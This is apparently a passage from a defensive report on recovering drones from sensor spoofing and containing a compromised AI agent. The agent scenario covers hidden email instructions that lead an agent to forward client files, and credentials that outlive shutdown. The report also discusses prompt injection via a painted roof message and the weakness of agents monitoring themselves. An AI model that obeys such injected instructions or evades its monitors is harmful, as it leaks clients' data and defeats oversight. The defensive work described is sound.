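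If malware has infected the flight software, the drone can restart from a copy in read-only memory, which the attacker can't alter. Some designs restart only after a crash. Others restart on a timer whether or not anything seems wrong, as *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) explains. After each restart the computer turns off all its outside connections, runs a safety controller and sets a hardware timer for the next restart. It then reconnects and starts the normal controller. At worst the malware runs for the whole interval between restarts. If that is ten seconds, the drone can travel 150 metres under the attacker's control.

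*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) aims to keep the machine physically safe even if nobody can keep the attacker out. After each restart, the safety controller moves the machine far enough from danger, and the system then sets the time of the next restart. Restarting alone may make it easier for the attacker to get back in, because the clean copy of the software has the same vulnerability.

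### Estimating the position and computing a way back

A restart doesn't tell the drone where it is. If the satellite position is false, the computer can go back to a checkpoint, a record of position, speed and attitude from before the attack. From there it works forward:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the recorded or estimated state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the command that the computer sent to the motors, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the drone responds. The computer repeats the calculation for every step since the checkpoint to estimate the present state. The drone uses the checkpoint only as the starting point for this calculation, whereas software restored from a checkpoint returns to its earlier state.

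Next, the computer needs commands that bring the drone from the estimated state to the target. A recovery method based on linear programming searches for a series of commands that stays within the motors' limits and reaches the target by a deadline. Suppose the drone is hovering 10 metres from the target and can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs at least 6.3 seconds to get there and stop. If the deadline is five seconds, no series of commands will work, and the designer needs another target for that case.

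A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) chooses the commands that minimise a total cost:

$$J = \sum_t \left[(x_t - x^*)^\top Q\,(x_t - x^*) + u_t^\top R\,u_t\right]$$

The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for being away from the target $x^*$, and $R$ sets the penalty for using the motors hard. The larger $Q$ is relative to $R$, the faster and rougher the return. According to Dash and colleagues, the regulator also keeps the machine in a safe state after it arrives, an improvement on their earlier linear-programming method.

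The LQR method assumes that every sensor may be compromised and ignores them all once the alarm sounds. It was tested on a drone under simulated attacks on two of the drone's five kinds of sensor. During take-off the drone should have levelled out at 10 metres, but without sensor feedback its computer underestimated the altitude and the drone climbed to 18 metres. A second attack, during landing, lengthened the descent by about 20 seconds, and the drone touched down 15 metres from its destination.

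Learned recovery replaces the calculation with a model trained on recorded trips. PID-Piper, an earlier system from the same group, uses machine learning to produce motor commands that remain reliable under attack. It tolerates errors up to a certain size, which is enough when only one sensor gives false readings. SpecGuard, a later system from that group, uses reinforcement learning to train a recovery policy to follow written safety rules (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025, *Drones that Think on their Feet*).

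### DeLorean: removing only the false sensors

The 18-metre climb suggests that a drone should keep using its good sensors, but it first has to identify them. Dash and colleagues built a system, DeLorean, that does this.

DeLorean relies on a separate detector to raise the alarm. It then measures how much each of 19 quantities, including position, speed, acceleration, tilt and magnetic field, changed between successive steps. Each quantity is tied to a particular sensor. To set the limits, the researchers flew or drove each vehicle on 15 to 25 trips without attacks and took the median change plus three standard deviations. For their self-built drone, the limits for east-west and north-south position were 3.4 and 5.1 metres. If two changes within the last four steps exceed the limit, DeLorean treats the sensor as false. It uses a factor graph, which breaks a large probability calculation into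 small pieces. Each piece returns only one or zero, so the result for a single quantity is close to a plain rule.

DeLorean then removes the attacked sensors from the control loop. It estimates the missing values by working forward from checkpoints with a model of the vehicle's motion, as described above. An LQR controller uses these estimates and live readings from the remaining sensors to steer the vehicle. Normal control resumes when the detector no longer reports an attack.

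The researchers tested it on three real drones, a real ground rover, a simulated drone and a simulated rover. A trip counted as a success if the vehicle ended less than 10 metres from its destination without crashing or stalling. They chose 10 metres because ordinary GPS is off by about 5 metres at both the start and the end of a trip.

| Kinds of sensor attacked | PID-Piper, simulated | LQR alone, simulated | DeLorean, simulated | DeLorean, real vehicles |
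|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% | 80–90% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Overall, about 93% of the trips succeeded. None of the real vehicles crashed, and those that failed ended 15.6 metres from the target on average. When all five kinds of sensor give false readings, DeLorean has no good sensors to keep and performs the same as LQR alone. Keeping the good sensors also saves time. With one sensor attacked, trips took 2.4% longer with DeLorean and 14.5% longer with LQR alone. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, who built a different recovery algorithm, also did slightly better when they kept the good sensors.

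These results have several limitations. The researchers had no equipment to attack the sensors physically, so they added errors to the readings in software. They assumed that the path was free of obstacles, that the trip began outside the attacked area and that each attack reached no further than 200 metres. Attacks lasted 20 to 30 seconds in the flights they describe in detail. A transmitter that covers a whole district would be a harder test. The researchers also ran the competing methods themselves. The 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 15 to 20% for simpler ways of diagnosing the sensors, comes from 20 simulated flights per method, so it represents a single flight.

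*Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) recorded about 100 to 120 minutes of flight with a self-built drone, both in normal conditions and under four kinds of attack, and repeated each scenario ten times. It used the data to train and test a detector, so it doesn't fill the gap in the evidence on recovery.

An attack that starts gently may corrupt the checkpoint records before anyone notices it. DeLorean records in blocks of 15 to 18.5 seconds, slightly longer than the time a slow GPS attack went undetected in the researchers' trials. When the alarm comes, it discards the current block and uses the previous one. But an attack can begin near the end of one block and set off the alarm in the next, so that both blocks are contaminated. In one test, a slowly growing error began at 10 seconds and the alarm came at 25, by which time the drone was 3.28 metres off course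 and DeLorean had saved false records. The drone still recovered because the error was small. A stricter rule would count back from the alarm by the longest known detection delay and discard everything recorded since then, regardless of block boundaries, but recovery would then start from an older position.

### How long the drone can fly without GPS

An old starting position matters because errors grow quickly once GPS is gone. Motion sensors measure acceleration. The computer adds up the acceleration to get the speed, and adds up the speed to get the position, so a small constant error $b$ in the acceleration leads to a position error of

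$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

If the drone's estimate of its tilt were wrong by only 0.3 degrees, a little of gravity would look like sideways acceleration, giving an error of 0.05 metres per second squared. This error puts the position 2.5 metres out after 10 seconds, 10 metres after 20 seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

If the drone must land within a distance $E$ of the intended point, the time from the last reliable position to touchdown can be at most $\sqrt{2E/b}$. With DeLorean's 10-metre limit, that is 20 seconds. But the clock starts before the alarm. In the running example the sensors disagree for 10 seconds before the drone reacts, and a descent from 60 metres at 3 metres a second takes another 20. The time left for flying to a landing site is therefore

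$$T_{\text{fly}} = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{b}} - T_{\text{detect}} - T_{\text{descent}} = 20 - 10 - 20 = -10 \text{ seconds}$$

The drone can't meet the limit even if it starts descending as soon as the alarm sounds. It would touch down 30 seconds after its last reliable position, with an error of 22.5 metres. It needs a larger clear area, better sensors, a lower route or a faster descent.

| Clear distance around the landing point | Flying time left, error 0.05 m/s² | Flying time left, error 0.01 m/s² |
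|---|---|---|
| 10 m | none | 15 s |
| 20 m | none | 33 s |
| 40 m | 10 s | 59 s |

With the poorer sensors and a 40-metre clearing, the drone has 10 seconds, enough to fly 150 metres at full speed. The company could check before take-off that every point on a route has such a clearing within reach. It should allow a margin, because the formula assumes the starting position is known exactly. If the last good GPS reading was 5 metres out, only 5 of the 10 metres remain and the total time drops from 20 seconds to 14.

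The hover in the first example avoids this drift because the camera tracks fixed points on the ground. In fog or over dark water, the camera has nothing to track, so the limits above apply. The company therefore needs separate rules for when the camera can and can't track the ground.

Drones can also help each other correct their positions. If false signals shift all 30 aircraft by the same amount, the distances between them still look right, so comparing reported positions won't expose the attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) gives some drones an independent way to find their absolute position, such as a camera, and uses the distances between drones to correct the others. In 20 simulated runs with eight vehicles, the corrected positions were 0.39 metres out, while GPS had drifted by 10.1 metres. Against a slow shift lasting 400 seconds, the errors were about half a metre.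 So a company might not need an expensive backup sensor on every drone if the fleet flies close enough together to measure the distances.

### When the attacker can move the machinery

All these methods assume that the computer controls the actuators, the parts that move the machine. An attacker who can also operate them may undo the recovery. In *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks*, Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2025) examine this case for machines that work in separate steps. Their controller normally blocks certain actions at certain moments, but the attacker makes one of them happen anyway.

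Under one definition, a system is recoverable if, from every state in which it could first detect an attack, it has a path to a robust region, a set of states in which the actuators the attacker controls can't do anything. This definition applies even if nobody shuts the attacker out after detecting the attack. The path must avoid unsafe states and states where the attacker can act again, and events that the controller can't prevent must not lead to such states either. If one of these events pushes the system off the path, another path with the same properties must exist.

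The researchers modelled a miniature factory in which a conveyor belt carries red and blue parts past two pushers. The first pusher should push red parts off the belt, and the second should push off blue ones. In the robust region the pushers stay idle, and a gripper takes each part for sorting by hand. If the attacker controls the first pusher and knocks a blue part into the red buffer, the gripper can still send it for manual sorting. The factory is also recoverable if the attacker controls only the second pusher, but not if both pushers are vulnerable. For example, if the attacker fires the second pusher while a red part is at the first one, the only way back to the robust region uses the first pusher, which the attacker can also operate.

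The drone company therefore needs to check what each emergency measure depends on. A parachute that opens on a command sent over the same radio link as the motor commands may not help if an attacker controls that link. The company would have to find this out at the design stage, because no command can create a separate path to the parachute if the drone was built without one.

A proof of this kind holds only for the machine as modelled. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Ghafouri and Koutsoukos, 2016) offers a similar guarantee for cars at a crossing. Once a detector raises an alarm, the cars switch to manual driving or a fail-safe controller. For attacks too small to detect, a supervisor works out every position the cars could be in and allows only speeds that are safe for all of them. The proof assumes that each car moves at the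 commanded speed, give or take a bounded disturbance, that no attack lasts longer than a known maximum, and that the first position reading for each car is genuine. A car sliding on ice could break the first assumption, and an attacker who makes a nonexistent car appear to approach the crossing breaks the last. The proof for the parcel drone would likewise not hold if its model describes four working rotors and one of them has failed.

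### Letting an AI system choose the landing site

Most recovery methods also need a target stored in advance, but a roof that was empty when the company surveyed it for drone landings may have people on it today. Alvaro Cardenas, a security researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argues in a submission to the US government, *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, that recovery will fail if the safe areas are missing from memory or no longer safe. He adds that a remote operator may be too slow to step in, and proposes that an AI system choose the landing site from the drone's camera images.

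In the design by Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, a Simplex-type controller still flies the drone, while a language model that can interpret images sets the target, such as a band of permitted heights or the coordinates of a roof. They warn that the model might pick a place that is unsafe or that the drone can't reach, take too long, or follow misleading input from an attacker. They plan a verifier that would check each target before the drone acts on it. To reduce the effect of malicious input, they would also compare the model's answers to several partly masked versions of the same request.

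Ortiz and colleagues, from the same group with partners in Stockholm, later tested the idea in a simulated city. Software finds up to five flat surfaces in the camera image, and the model ranks them. The drone moves above the top-ranked surface, and the model checks it again before the drone descends. If the model rejects the site, the process starts over. The model's instructions require it to always choose a surface.

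On two prepared scenes with an obviously good roof, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, chose a safe surface every time in clear weather. The researchers then started the drone from 20 places across the city. It landed safely in 15 cases, always on an open roof. It landed twice on roofs crowded with ventilation equipment and twice on highways. In the remaining run, the model rejected a clear roof because of two birds that weren't there, and the drone later reached the limit of ten rounds and had to land anyway. With only 20 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

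The two highway landings show a difficulty with judging a landing site from a picture. In one, the picture showed an empty road, but traffic could arrive at any moment. In the other, a vehicle was already on the road, but the alternatives looked worse. A human supervisor might make the same mistakes, but the study did not compare the model with humans.

Response time is another problem. GPT-5 took 25.8 seconds on average to respond, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took 3.8. A round needs two responses and most safe landings took about 2.2 rounds, so with GPT-5 the drone would spend nearly two minutes just waiting for responses. That is acceptable for a drone that can hover by camera with nine minutes of battery left. But the drone in the drift example would move almost 17 metres during the first response, and the picture the model was judging would no longer show what was underneath. Newer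 models may be faster and more accurate, but the delay also depends on the connection. The largest models run in data centres, and an attacker who jams the radio link cuts the drone off from them. GPT-5 nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested, often rejected good roofs because of their texture.

The tests also assumed that the camera and laser scanner could be trusted. The simulated drone took its position from satellite and motion sensors, whose readings an attacker may have falsified. The researchers plan to add misleading text and symbols to the scenes. A message painted on a roof could act as a prompt injection and steer the drone to where the attacker is waiting.

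The parcel company could more cautiously store surveyed landing sites in advance and use the model only to reject a site that looks occupied. If the model then detected birds that weren't there, the drone would fly farther to the next stored site, if it had time. If the model doesn't return a result within its share of the time budget, the drone goes to the nearest stored site without the model's check.

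## Containing a compromised software agent

The accounting firm's agent can do harm only because other systems accept its permissions. The mail service lets it read the shared mailbox because it presents an access token, a string of characters that proves permission for a limited time. It edits scripts through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the firm unplugs the agent's machine, the token and the account keep working for anything that has a copy of their credentials. That could be a second instance of the agent, a scheduled job it set up earlier, or the outsider, if the agent forwarded the token along with the client files.

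ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists "authorization-scoped containment" among the areas that participants in the May workshop thought needed more work. In practice this means restricting what the agent's identity may do, wherever the agent runs. The firm can only do that if it knows which identities the agent has, and many companies don't. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, says AI systems create service accounts, keys, tokens and trust links between agents that never appear in the inventories responders use. He wants a list of all of them, each with a human owner, the business function that depends on it and a tested procedure for revoking it. The accounting firm's list might have only four entries.

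A recent leak shows why the list should also name the issuer of each key. According to Lebanon24, OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to 1,700 dollars in one night. Only the provider that issued a key could revoke it, and the account holder, who had to request this, might not have known about the leak. This account comes from the article sponsored by BeyondTrust, but the point about issuers holds for any key that an agent stores.

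### The order of the steps

The firm's mail server already holds the agent's messages to unfamiliar addresses for ten minutes. With that measure running, the responder works through six steps:

1. Copy the evidence that will vanish when the agent stops, if there is time.
2. End the agent's running sessions.
3. Revoke its credentials at every issuer.
4. Disable its tools at the receiving end, for example by blocking its account on the mail server.
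5. Quarantine its memory and the documents it retrieved.
6. Look for other agents with the same exposure.

SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six things to collect: the prompt and context, the inventory of tools, the log of actions and decisions, the record of who delegated which authority, the outputs and where they went, and a snapshot of the configuration. The context, meaning all the information available to the model when it acted, is usually the first to be lost. The mail server and the repository keep their own logs, so responders can collect those later.

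Ending the sessions comes before revocation because one command can do it, while revocation may require going to several issuers. However, Saul warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on its work, and that improvised containment sometimes does more damage than the attacker. For example, an agent stopped halfway through renaming 400 client folders leaves half of them with their old names.

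At step three, the responder should start with the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for new access tokens. If it still works, the agent can fetch another access token. Step four catches any credential missing from the list. At step five, the responder moves the malicious email and any suspicious memory notes to a place the agent can't read, because deleting them would destroy evidence.

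The last step covers other agents that read the same mailbox, share a credential or run on the same model. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved a group of agents, so stopping one would not have ended it.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

Revoking a token doesn't always take effect at once. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so they keep accepting it until it expires.

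Suppose the agent makes 30 tool calls a minute, six of which send messages, and the person on call takes 12 minutes to respond and decide. Suppose also that ending the sessions doesn't help, because an outsider has copied the token and uses it at the same rate. The number of calls is

$$N = r\,(T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{token}})$$

where $r$ is the number of calls per minute, $T_{\text{wait}}$ the time before the decision to revoke, and $T_{\text{token}}$ the time for which the token still works afterwards.

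| | Token works for 5 more minutes | Token works for 60 more minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Calls during the 12-minute wait | 360 | 360 |
| Calls after the decision | 150 | 1,800 |
| **Total** | **510** | **2,160** |
| Total if the wait were 2 minutes | 210 | 1,860 |
| Total if software revoked the token immediately | 150 | 1,800 |

Cutting the response time to two minutes prevents 59% of the calls with the short token, but only 14% with the long one. A firm whose tokens last an hour should therefore shorten them before it pays for a quicker on-call service. These percentages are for the worst case, because a token issued some time before the decision has less time left.

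An agent with a five-minute token has to renew it at least 12 times an hour, and stops working within five minutes if the issuer goes down. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for an office agent. TechRadar's contributor also recommends short-lived credentials, and wants each agent to have its own. If the agent borrows an employee's credential, revoking it also locks out the employee, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

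The block on the mail server works however long the token lasts. If the person on call freezes the queue of held messages at minute 12, only the 12 messages from the first two minutes will have left the firm, whether the token lasts another 5 minutes or 60.

### Containment by architecture

The Coalition for Secure AI groups short-term containment measures by how the system is built. The right-hand column adds the problems each measure does not address.

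| Architecture | Containment measures | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | Validate inputs, filter content, lower the temperature | Instructions that pass the filter |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge the conversation history | The source that planted the false memory |
| Model that retrieves documents | Quarantine the data source, validate what the model retrieves | Instructions already in the context or memory |
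| Agent with tools | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check that permissions are minimal | Credentials that somebody has copied |
| Agent with tools and retrieval | Combine the measures above and secure the interfaces | Whatever the chosen combination misses |

The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it may make rare bad answers less likely, but a model that usually follows a hidden instruction will probably follow it even more often at a low temperature.

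The accounting agent has memory, retrieval and tools, so the firm needs most of the table. The Coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection would not be enough on its own. Its response depends on where the instruction came from. It suspends the session if a user typed the instruction, and takes the agent offline if the instruction was in the agent's configuration. If the instruction was in a retrieved document, the closest match to the firm's email, it filters the document and alerts the security team. That could work if the filter catches the text before the agent acts. Once the agent has started forwarding files, the firm also has to stop it, and the playbook never revokes the agent's credentials.

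The playbook for poisoned memory suspends access to the affected part of the memory and isolates the session. Analysts then compare the suspicious entries with earlier harmless ones, delete or relabel the malicious entries, and retrain or reset the agent if the attack has changed how it plans.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

The fifth of the October 2026 federal practices covers evidence, and the sixth covers shutdown. The National Law Review reports that operators should preserve model weights, intermediate training checkpoints, the agent's environment and the network logs, as far as the investigation needs them. They should also keep records of the actions and tool calls that their controls rejected, which show what else the agent tried to do. The logs need reliable timestamps, protection against tampering and enough detail to reconstruct each step, including the model's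 recorded reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a related model might share the same flaw.

Under the sixth practice, the operator's systems automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. Staff then revoke every credential the agent accessed, rebuild the compromised environments and close any route the agent could use to return, such as a backdoor in code or a hidden communication channel. According to The Vanguard USA, the shutdown policies should cover unintended activity, control failures, monitor outages and tampering with monitors. The accounting firm would do well to adopt the rule on outages, because even if an outage looks like a routine IT fault, nobody can see what the agent is doing until the monitor is working again.

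If the firm rents its model over the internet, it can't follow the advice on weights. It can still record the model version, the settings and the standing instructions it gave the agent, and ask the provider to keep the rest.

Automatic shutdown is hard to combine with the Coalition for Secure AI's advice to make forensic copies before containment. An agent making 30 calls a minute would make another 60 during two minutes of copying. But stopping it first may lose evidence that a replay can't recreate. If a model follows an email's hidden instruction in one run out of five, an investigator who replays the email ten times has about an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of never seeing the misbehaviour, and might clear the email that caused the incident. The Coalition therefore advises operators to save the model's raw output during normal operation.

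Logging every prompt, output and tool call where the agent can't alter the record removes most of the conflict between stopping the agent quickly and preserving evidence. An abrupt stop then loses only what was in the machine's working memory. If the agent runs on a virtual machine, the firm can often suspend the machine, which stops the agent and preserves that memory. The logs still raise storage and privacy concerns because the firm's prompts contain its clients' tax affairs. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile such records, before an incident, with their retention schedules and duties to minimise data. When there is no log and no way to suspend the agent, the responder should compare the harm from a few more minutes of activity with the value of copying the memory first. Stopping the agent is better if client files are being sent outside the firm.

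Investigators also need to protect their own tools. An AI assistant asked to summarise the evidence reads the malicious email too, so the Coalition recommends running such tools in an isolated environment.

### AIR: incident response inside the agent's loop

People are too slow for some of this work, so researchers have tried to build it into the agent. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that follows written rules after each step the agent takes. Each rule has a trigger, which names the tool whose use activates the rule, a check, which describes an incident in ordinary language, and a remedy. One example applies whenever the agent runs Python code. It checks whether "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory", and if so tells the agent to delete the copy and make sure no others remain.

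After the agent plans a step, calls a tool and looks at the result, AIR finds the rules whose trigger matches the tool. The agent then compares their checks with the state of its environment and its recent history. If a check matches, the harmful step has already happened, so the agent carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the original task. Finally, it writes a guardrail, a new rule that applies to plans before they are carried out. In the example, the guardrail blocks any later plan to copy files from system directories into user folders.

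The researchers tested AIR on three agents that used GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulation, and one operated a web browser. They wrote the rules by hand from the risk categories in the benchmarks, and judged by hand whether an incident had happened and whether the response had worked. The figures in the table are sums of their counts for the individual categories.

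| | Code agent | Household agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that led to an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Incidents remedied | 122 of the 122 in categories where a remedy was possible | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Recurrence prevented | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |
| Time to check | 6.9 s | 8.6 s | 11.7 s |
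| Time to contain and recover | 10.5 s | 22.2 s | 25.9 s |
| Time to write a guardrail | 49 s | 94 s | 36 s |
| Extra time on safe tasks | not measured | 44% | 40% |

The most important figure for the accounting firm is the 122. In 18 of the code agent's 25 categories, including reading, deleting or publishing sensitive files, the researchers treated the damage as irreversible and didn't score the remedy. AIR could detect these incidents and try to prevent the next one. Even if the office agent used AIR, the first client file would leave before the check began, so the firm would still need the hold on its mail server.

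The detection rate is also a little uncertain. Xiao and colleagues count 30 programs in which the code agent left out a necessary default case, and AIR flagged 19 of them. They attribute the gap to the agent often failing to produce the intended bug, but they had defined the 30 as tasks that led to an actual incident. Either the count of incidents is too high or AIR missed 11.

AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks that closely resembled dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. With so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. AIR also raised none on 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent completed only eight of them, so that result is weaker evidence. The researchers did not run this kind of test on the code agent, the one most like the office agent.

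AIR also slows the agent down. A seven-second check after every call would cut an agent that makes 30 calls a minute to fewer than seven. Simple filters could reduce the delay by starting a check only when code contains a risky command.

Two further experiments tested parts of the system. In the first, the agent had no written remedies and had to work out its own response. Success fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent, and responses took about 30% longer. (The 98% appears to count only detected incidents.) In the second, which tested the guardrails, the researchers ran the same sample of tasks three times and let AIR add and refine its rules between runs. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household agent, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent. This shows that the guardrails work against repeats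 of known incidents, but it is weaker evidence that they work against new ones. The researchers also didn't count how many legitimate tasks the guardrails blocked.

All of this depends on good rules. When GPT-5 wrote them from a few examples, detection was 85% for the code agent, 96% for the household agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some rules were too narrow, covering a metal fork in the microwave but no other metal object. Others were so broad that they treated the microwave itself as a fire hazard, and some prescribed impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. The researchers conclude that people need to check such rules. Even rules written by hand would probably do worse in a real office than in the study, because nobody there has a benchmark's list of risk categories to write from.

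A more basic weakness is that the agent judges its own conduct. If a hidden instruction has misled the model, the firm relies on that same model to notice and to clean up. The October practices instead recommend monitors that the agent can't influence. Xiao and colleagues accept that reliability may fall on complex tasks, and suggest that the agent report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person or a second check. They didn't test AIR against an attacker who tried to influence its checks. For now AIR looks useful as a fast first layer for mistakes and known hazards, but the power to revoke credentials should stay outside the agent.

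### Reversing some actions and repairing others

Once the agent has stopped, the firm reviews the mail server and repository logs and sorts the agent's actions by whether they are still reversible.

| What the agent did | Staff can reverse it | Afterwards they have to |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarded a client file | While the mail server holds the message | Ask the recipient to delete it and tell the client |
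| Added a line to a script | Until the build system publishes the script | Publish a corrected version and warn everyone who ran the old one |
| Deleted a document | As long as a backup exists | Reconstruct it from other records |
| Stored a false note in its memory | Until it acts on the note | Remove the note and review everything it did since |
| Read a password in an email | Never | Replace the password |

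Most of the agent's 510 calls may have been reads. Although reads look harmless in a log, the firm has to replace every password or key the agent read, because it can't tell whether the agent passed them on. It also can't rely on a recipient's promise to delete a file, especially if the recipient is the attacker.

Reversible actions come first, in order of deadline. The altered script comes right after the mail queue, so someone should remove the added line before anyone writes to clients.

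## Pushing a fix under emergency change control

Removing the line that the agent added to the accounting firm's script is a change to a live system. Somebody in a hurry might delete the wrong line, or restore an old copy of the script that lacks last month's corrections. The drone company risks more if it sends new navigation software to 30 aircraft in one afternoon, since one mistake could ground or crash the whole fleet. Change control is the set of rules an organisation uses to catch such mistakes before they reach a live system. An emergency leaves less time to follow these rules, so the organisation has to decide beforehand which ones it can relax.

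### Standard, normal and emergency changes

IT departments usually sort changes into three kinds, following ITIL, a widely used set of guidance for running IT services. A standard change is routine and low-risk, so staff follow a procedure its owner has already approved. A normal change needs its own assessment, approval and scheduled date, and a committee may review the larger ones. An emergency change still needs assessment and approval, but from one or two people whom staff can reach at any hour.

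NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, sets the rules for US federal systems. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which changes it will control, review each proposal with security and privacy in mind, and record the decision. An optional addition to CM-3 requires testing before the change becomes final. CM-4 requires the organisation to analyse a change's likely effects on security and privacy before making it. SP 800-128, NIST's guide to managing configurations, allows for changes that can't wait for the full process, but calls for a procedure to handle them and a review afterwards.

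At the accounting firm, the automatic block on the agent's outgoing mail works like a standard change, because the firm approved it in advance. Moving the agent to a newer model would be a normal change. A filter that an employee writes this afternoon to catch one malicious email is an emergency change. The firm will have fewer fixes to assess under pressure if it approves more of them in advance.

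Teams that find the normal route slow may be tempted to call their changes emergencies. To prevent this, the firm can ask whoever requests an emergency change to state how soon harm could occur and how long the normal route would take. Once the mail block is on, for example, the agent can't send any more client files, so a rewrite of its instructions can probably wait for the normal route.

### What an emergency may shorten

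An emergency may shorten the committee's review to a phone call with one person and narrow the testing. Before the drone company releases new navigation software, it should test navigation, landing and the lost-link routine, because a fault in any of these could injure somebody. Battery life tests and most of the paperwork can wait until the next day.

The change still needs a named approver, who should not be the person who wrote the fix. In a sample table of roles from the Coalition for Secure AI, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry out the shutdown, and the legal department advises. The Coalition also recommends deciding in advance who may deploy new model weights. At a firm of twelve people, the commander may be a partner, with a deputy for when the partner is unavailable. Waiting for legal advice makes sense if the shutdown affects thousands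 of customers, but for an office agent the firm can tell its lawyer afterwards.

The approver has to approve one particular file, which engineers identify by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Engineers also sign the file so that the drones can reject any other. Without these steps, an engineer might test one version and release another, or an attacker might send the drones a false update. A valid signature shows only who released the file, so it can't replace testing.

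Someone also has to test the rollback by installing the fix on a spare unit and then returning it to the old version. If the new software breaks a drone's radio, the drone can't receive a command to roll back. It should therefore keep the old version in a separate part of its memory and return to it automatically if the new one fails to start or doesn't contact the company within, say, five minutes. The old version still contains the vulnerability, so a drone that has rolled back should stay on the ground.

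The company must also monitor the fix, even in an emergency. It should decide before the release which readings will make it stop, because people who have worked all night on a fix tend to explain away its first failures. In the review afterwards, the company covers the tests that staff postponed and decides whether to keep the fix. It should set a date for this review, because a workaround that causes no trouble can easily stay in place for years, beyond the limits that Nelson and colleagues set.

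### Five fixes for an AI system

The Coalition for Secure AI's advice on containment and repair includes five kinds of fix but doesn't rank them. The table orders them roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are rough estimates that depend on how much the operator prepared.

| Fix | Time needed | What to retest | How the fix can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool | Minutes | Tasks that used the tool, and what the agent does without it | Work stops, or the agent finds another route |
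| Filter inputs | Minutes to hours | The attack in several wordings, and a sample of ordinary messages | The filter blocks legitimate messages |
| Change settings or instructions | Hours | The attack, many times over, and all common tasks | Behaviour changes in unrelated tasks |
| Roll back the model | Hours, if the old version is at hand | Tool calls, standing instructions and known old faults | Faults that the newer version had fixed return |
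| Retrain the model | Days to weeks | Everything | New faults can appear anywhere |

Side effects also tend to be harder to predict further down the table. If the firm disables the agent's ability to send mail, everyone can see what stops working. But an agent still trying to finish its task might put a client's file in the code repository instead, where more people can read it, so the firm should watch what the agent does next. The equivalent on a drone, ignoring the satellite receiver, is much riskier because the drone soon loses track of its position if it can't navigate by camera.

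Even a fairly accurate filter can do harm. If the firm receives 400 legitimate emails a day and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, it blocks eight a day, and one of those could be a tax office letter with a deadline. Holding suspicious messages for a person to read is better than deleting them. The filter may also be too narrow. If it looks only for white text on a white background, it will miss the same instruction inside an attached document.

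The model applies the agent's instructions to every task, so even a small edit can have unintended effects. If the firm adds the sentence "Never send attachments outside the firm", the agent may stop sending clients their finished tax returns. It may also still follow instructions in malicious emails some of the time, because the model processes the new rule and the attacker's text together and doesn't reliably give the rule priority.

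Testing such a fix takes many runs, since a few successes may be luck. To be 95% confident that the agent now follows the instruction in fewer than one run in a hundred, the firm needs 299 runs without a failure. At one minute each, these take about five hours in sequence, or less if the firm runs several at once. The result applies only to the wordings the firm tested.

Rolling back the model helps if the newer version introduced the fault. It probably won't help the accounting firm, because an older model is likely to follow hidden instructions at least as readily. If a firm rents its model, the provider may also have withdrawn the old version. The Coalition lists rollback both as a quick containment measure and as a repair, but it is a repair only if someone has shown that the old version doesn't have the flaw.

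Retraining can remove something the model learned from poisoned data, but the faster fixes can only block it or work around it. Engineers must clean the data first, or the model will learn the same thing again. They must also repeat all the tests the original model passed, because training a model to distrust forwarded emails could make it ignore a client's real request. The accounting firm rents its model, so it has to ask the provider to retrain it.

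An operator can use several of these in turn. The firm might disable sending within minutes, add a filter in the afternoon, change the instructions the next day and then restore the agent's mail tool. The firm should avoid making two changes at once, because staff can't then tell which one caused a new problem.

### Releasing the fix to a trial group

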